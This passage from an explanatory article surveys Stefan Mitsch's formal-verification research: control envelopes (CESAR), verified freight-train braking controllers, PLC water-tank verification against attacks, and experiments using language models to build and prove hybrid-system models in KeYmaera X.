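Perception is a harder problem for all these methods. The aircraft networks receive a few numbers, such as relative height and vertical speed. A network that looks for pedestrians receives an image, and no known formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so there is no definition to prove the network correct against. DARPA made a similar contrast on a slide in its briefing for programme applicants, which said engineers can provide safety assurance for manual braking by wire but not for automatic braking that relies on a trained perception network. Mitsch's proofs start from positions and speeds, so they can't help if the camera software overlooks a pedestrian.

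When a network fails the proof, Mitsch suggests retraining it on the failures or guarding it in the regions where it is known to be wrong. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, object that retraining changes the network everywhere and can introduce new faults. Their method works backwards from a violation to an earlier point where a different decision could still have prevented it, and changes the controller only there. They used it to repair controllers for cruise control, docking and driving. The method requires a controller that divides all possible states into finitely many cells and has one fixed action for each. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, instead verify the network throughout training, aiming to produce one that simple checks can verify.

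Kresse and colleagues also warn that blocking only the actions whose next state is unsafe is not enough, because by then a car may already be going too fast to stop. Mitsch's monitors avoid this problem by rejecting any action that would break the invariant, but someone has to find that invariant first.

### Where the envelope comes from

In *CESAR*, which Mitsch co-wrote, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) point out that engineers are good at describing a system and listing its possible actions, but that working out exactly when each action is safe is much harder, and most first designs are wrong. The engineer writes a model with blanks for these conditions, and the CESAR algorithm fills them in so that the envelope is safe and as permissive as possible. With a more permissive envelope, a guard intervenes unnecessarily less often.

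The paper's example is a train at position $p$ with speed $v$ that must not pass a point $e$. It can accelerate at $A$ or brake at $B$, and its controller acts at least every $T$ seconds. CESAR treats this as a game in which the controller picks the action and the environment decides how long to wait before the next turn, up to $T$. It first has to find the states from which the controller can win forever. An endless game is hard to calculate, so CESAR replaces it with one that is no easier for the controller, in which the train may only brake. Nothing is lost here, because if full braking can't save the train, nothing else can. The result is the invariant

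$$e - p > \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

Accelerating is then safe exactly when the train will still satisfy this invariant at its next turn:

$$e - p > vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B}$$

With the numbers of the braking example, the two conditions come to 10 metres and 11.41 metres, the same as before.

In other problems, where the controller has to switch between several actions to stay safe, CESAR can search for strategies with up to $n$ switches. The envelope it finds is still safe but may leave out some states that a better controller could handle.

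CESAR handles only models of one fixed shape, in which a controller and the physics alternate and the aim is to avoid danger. In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025), Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, again including Mitsch, extended the idea to every game that dGL can express. The environment can now make its own moves, and the controller may have a goal to reach as well as dangers to avoid.

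In their introductory example, a point moves along a line and has to stay above zero. In each round, the controller can either add a fixed amount $a$ to the velocity any number of times or subtract 1 from the velocity and choose a new $a$. The environment then lets the point move for any length of time, so the controller eventually loses if the velocity is negative. Subtracting is therefore safe only if the velocity is at least 1. If the velocity is −3 and $a$ is 1, the controller must add at least three times. The envelope contains all these conditions and allows every other choice.

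An envelope can also be built starting from the network. Bayani and Mitsch (2020) built *Fanoos*, a tool that explains what a learned system does in as much or as little detail as the user wants. A user can ask what a controller does when the car ahead is far away, or when it brakes hard. The answers could fill the blanks in a model, and a theorem prover could then check whether the behaviour they describe is safe. Mitsch still listed this as an open challenge in 2024 because it requires much closer integration of the explanation tool, the envelope synthesis and the prover.

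## What has he worked on at DePaul since 2023?

Mitsch joined DePaul's School of Computing as an associate professor in September 2023 and teaches programming languages and software development there. According to his DePaul University faculty profile, *Stefan Mitsch*, he is particularly interested in using ideas from both subjects to design systems and prove them safe.

He runs ProVE-Lab, whose name stands for "ProVE, Validate, Execute". The lab tries to make proofs about a model also hold for the machine itself. It lists student projects on translating verified models into robot software, monitoring the stability of a drone's flight path, and writing control code for industrial training robots. One student built an extension for writing models and proofs in the code editor VS Code.

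The larger projects mostly continue work that Mitsch began in Pittsburgh, often with the same people. Platzer's recent papers list his affiliation as the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. Aditi Kabra, the first author of CESAR, has published from Carnegie Mellon and is also listed as a member of ProVE-Lab.

### Stopping a freight train

His work on trains started before he moved to DePaul. A freight train has to stop before the end of its movement authority, the stretch of track it has permission to use. It may hit another train if it stops too late, and it wastes track if it stops far too early.

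In *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (2022), Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer designed controllers and proved that they never let a train in the model pass that point. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) funded the work. Its model includes slopes, curves, air and rolling resistance, and air brakes, which take time to reach full force because the pressure change has to travel along the train. Earlier proofs ignored at least two of these effects. For example, a 2017 proof with Mitsch as first author left out slopes and curves.

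The controller follows the same rule as in CESAR's train example: the train may accelerate only if it could still stop in time by braking from the next decision on. In the simplest version, the free track it needs is

$$vT + \frac{A + m}{2}T^2 + \frac{(v + (A + m)T)^2}{2(B - m)}.$$

The only new symbol is $m$, the acceleration that gravity adds on the steepest downhill slope of the line. A train that travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 625 metres to stop on level track. On a 1% downhill slope, gravity cancels about 0.1 m/s² of the braking, so the train needs about 780 metres.

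Assuming the steepest slope everywhere is safe but wasteful, since the train then brakes about 155 metres too early on the level. The team therefore refined the formula in three steps:

- They replaced the steepest slope with the current one plus the most it could change before the next decision. This was circular at first, because the change depends on the train's speed and the speed depends on the slope. They got out of the circle by using the steepest slope once, to calculate a rough upper limit on the speed.
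- They took account of the growing force of the air brakes.
- They included resistance. The exact solution contains trigonometric functions, which put it beyond any general decision procedure, so they used a polynomial approximation and proved that it is on the safe side wherever the controller relies on it.

They then simulated a loaded train of 75 cars entering a dip at 60 mph, and compared their controller with an existing braking algorithm from an FRA report. The older algorithm predicts the stopping distance by numerical simulation and adds a generous safety margin. It stopped the train 2,021 feet (616 metres) short, although the goal was to stop no more than 1,000 feet short. The verified controller stopped it 332 feet (101 metres) short. Without its margin, the older algorithm overshot by 9 feet.

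The team had tried 400 possible end points and picked one of the 19 for which the older algorithm's prediction was too short, so this comparison doesn't show the average gain. In another simulation, on a hilltop, the verified controller stopped 528 feet short and the older one 1,539 feet short. But the proof assumes the locomotives can hold the train on the steepest slope, and in that test they were too weak to do so, so the theorem didn't cover the run.

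### SafeRails

SafeRails is the attempt to bring this work to industry. Its website describes a startup whose first product is a verified train protection system, software that brakes a train when it is about to leave its safe envelope. Kabra worked on commercialising it as a Swartz Innovation Commercialization Fellow. According to DePaul University's *I-Corps*, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) contributed $50,000 for April 2024 to March 2026, with Mitsch as principal investigator. The grant was for interviewing potential customers and finding out whether the technology could be put into practice.

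According to the NSF award description, tests and simulations can check only finitely many of infinitely many scenarios, so engineers have to be conservative. A proof covers far more cases, which could allow railways to run more traffic on existing track and try AI-based train control within limits verified as safe. Kabra's account for non-specialists, *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), equates one proof with infinitely many simulations.

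That is true of the scenarios in the model, but railways would still need tests to find out whether the model fits their trains, because the figures for resistance and braking come from test runs and standards. The 2022 proof also assumes exact arithmetic, and the team left the step to executable code for later.

NSF lists the grant as closed. Neither NSF nor SafeRails reports a customer or a trial on a real railway. A US patent application, *Systems and Methods for Verifying Train Controllers* (2024), covers the method of the 2022 paper, including using ModelPlex to monitor the controller.

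### Water tanks and attackers

Water plants and power grids rely on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that repeatedly read sensors, run a program, and set valves and pumps. A program that controls a water tank doesn't describe the water or the tank, so checking only the program can't show whether the tank will overflow. In *HyPLC*, Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer (2019) built a translator that turns PLC code into dL, where engineers can add the physics and try to prove the system safe. It also turns verified controllers back into PLC code, and they proved that the translation preserves safety.

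They tried it on a water treatment testbed, where one tank feeds another. The existing code closed the inlet valve once the water reached a trigger level that engineers had chosen by experiment. KeYmaera X found cases in which either tank could overflow or the first could run too low.

Suppose the safe limit is 1,000 mm, the trigger is 950 mm and the PLC checks once a second. At 949 mm the valve stays open. If the inflow raises the water by 60 mm per second, the level passes the limit before the next check. The corrected code closes the valve when

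$$f > \frac{H - x}{\varepsilon},$$

where $f$ is the inflow, $H$ the limit, $x$ the current level and $\varepsilon$ the time between checks. In the example, 60 is more than 51, so the valve closes in time. If the inflow is only 5 mm per second, the valve can stay open until the level passes 995 mm. The new rule is therefore safer when water comes in fast and less restrictive when it comes in slowly.

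The team also compared both versions with four days of recorded data. The plant departed from the original code on 439 of about 40,000 occasions and from the verified code on 238. Many departures were small overshoots around the trigger levels, which the verified code can tolerate. HyPLC handled only one PLC running one task.

A later NSF project with the University of Utah and Carnegie Mellon set out to extend this to several tasks and several PLCs, and to attacks. DePaul University's *A Formal Verification and Implementation Stack for Programmable Logic Controllers* records $450,000 for March 2024 to September 2025, while the lab's own page dates the project 2023–2026. In a poster with the same title, Mitsch and Garcia (2024) express protection against attacks as

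$$[\text{attack}]\,\langle\text{control}\rangle\,\text{safe}.$$

In words, whatever the attack does, the controller has at least one response that keeps the system safe.

In *HyTwin*, Paul, Mitsch and Garcia (2025) also ask how quickly the response to an attack must come. They assume an attacker who can falsify sensor readings, change the control code or override valves and pumps, but can't physically reach the tank. A digital twin, a virtual copy of the plant that runs alongside it, checks for known attacks. It uses ModelPlex in reverse, raising an alarm when the readings fit the model of an attack.

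If an attacker forces the inlet valve open, the time left is $(H - x)/f$. At 949 mm and 5 mm per second, a second PLC that the attacker doesn't control has about ten seconds to close the valve. Paul and his co-authors call this time the mitigation horizon.

An attack is harder to detect if it makes the level look lower than it is by less than the alarm's tolerance. HyTwin can respond by opening an emergency drain when the worst-case time to overflow gets short. But an attacker could then fake a high reading to trigger the drain and empty the tank, so the method also has to calculate how long draining can safely continue.

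Paul and colleagues used a small testbed to test one attack, which forced a pump and a valve to stay open. A quick response kept the water below the safety threshold, but a delayed one did not. The test shows that delay matters, but one attack and two response times are too few to show much about how accurate the calculated horizon is.

### Language models as modellers

Writing the model and finding the proof have usually needed an expert in this research, and Mitsch has turned to large language models for both. NVIDIA funds the ProVE-Lab project "Proof-producing Conversations" (2025–2026), in which a language model supplies the ideas for a proof, and theorem provers and solvers check them and return counterexamples.

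*Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested the first job. Mitsch and Platzer were among the co-authors, and the NSF grant for industrial controllers paid for part of the work. The researchers gave OpenAI's language models 20 hard undergraduate physics problems about motion and asked for a dGL model of each. KeYmaera X checked the syntax, and the language model had up to three chances to repair errors. A second program then worked out when a player wins the game and compared the result with the textbook solution.

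When the prompts included solved examples, o3 solved 70% of the problems in at least one of five attempts, GPT-4.1 solved 45% and GPT-4o solved 20%. Without the examples, GPT-4o solved none. No model solved the remaining six problems, but the best attempt at each may have been correct and merely too complex for the checker.

One problem shows how easily a model can go wrong. A point covers the first half of a distance at, say, 30 km/h. It then travels at 10 km/h for half of the remaining time and at 20 km/h for the other half, so its average speed is 20 km/h. In the paper's first dGL version, a player moves the point through the three phases and wins if a proposed average speed gives the same distance. But the player also decides how long each phase lasts, and if all three last zero seconds, the point doesn't move and the player wins with any proposed speed, even 500 km/h. Setting a distance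 greater than zero in advance corrects the model.

A theorem prover would accept a proof that the player can always win the faulty game, because that is true. The study's checker found the mistake by comparing the model with the textbook solution. An engineer with a new machine has no such solution, but measurements from test runs can reveal that a model doesn't fit the machine.

### Language models as provers

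In March 2026, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, moved on to proofs. They chose five hard problems: a train with air brakes, a chemical reactor, the cooling system of a nuclear plant, a pair of oscillators and a forest with predators and prey. KeYmaera X's own automation could prove none of them. GPT-5 first analysed which player controls what, and then the following loop began:

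1. GPT-5 proposes a tactic.
2. KeYmaera X runs it. If the proof is complete, the loop ends. Otherwise, KeYmaera X reports where it got stuck.
3. GPT-5 summarises what it has learned so far and suggests what to try next. The summary goes into the next proposal.

With the summaries, GPT-5 proved all five problems. When it instead received the full list of earlier tactics and their results, it proved only two. The team had added the summaries because this long list contained little useful information. Five problems are a small sample, and each counted as solved if any of eight runs found a proof.

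In the forest problem, a forest department has to keep both populations above a minimum. It can add animals, but it doesn't know how long it will have to wait for the next chance. With $x$ prey and $y$ predators, the populations follow

$$x' = ax - bxy, \qquad y' = dxy - gy.$$

Both rates of change are zero when $x = g/d$ and $y = a/b$. Suppose these values are 100 prey and 40 predators. If the forest has 80 and 30, the department adds 20 prey and 10 predators, and the populations then stay the same however long the wait is. GPT-5 found this strategy and a 49-line proof that it works. Some lines prove that 1 = 1 to get around a bug in KeYmaera X that had blocked a legitimate step.

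The first four runs used up their $12 budget without finding this proof, but the next four found it for $3.60. The cooling system had taken a human expert three days, while the first four runs needed 47 minutes and $6.90.

KeYmaera X runs GPT-5's tactics through the same small core as any others, so a bad suggestion can't yield a false theorem. For example, if GPT-5 suggested that 110 prey and 40 predators would also stay constant, the proof would fail because KeYmaera X would calculate that the number of predators grows.

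In the second part of the study, the task was to produce control envelopes. As with CESAR, the user leaves blanks in the model, but here the user also describes the desired strategy in ordinary language. The program works backwards through the game, calculates the easy conditions itself and prompts GPT-5 to guess the hard ones. A solver or KeYmaera X checks each guess. If the check fails, GPT-5 decides whether to attempt a harder proof or go back and change an earlier guess. This worked for four of the five problems, whereas the group's previous tool solved none. OpenAI has since released stronger models than any used in the two studies.

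Users still have to check that the result is what they wanted. When the team removed the initial planning step, one of the verified solutions followed a different strategy from the one requested. A correct solution may also depend on conditions that the program has added. The forest strategy, for instance, works only if neither population starts above its constant level. The theorem doesn't apply to a forest that starts with 120 prey, because the department can add animals but not remove them.
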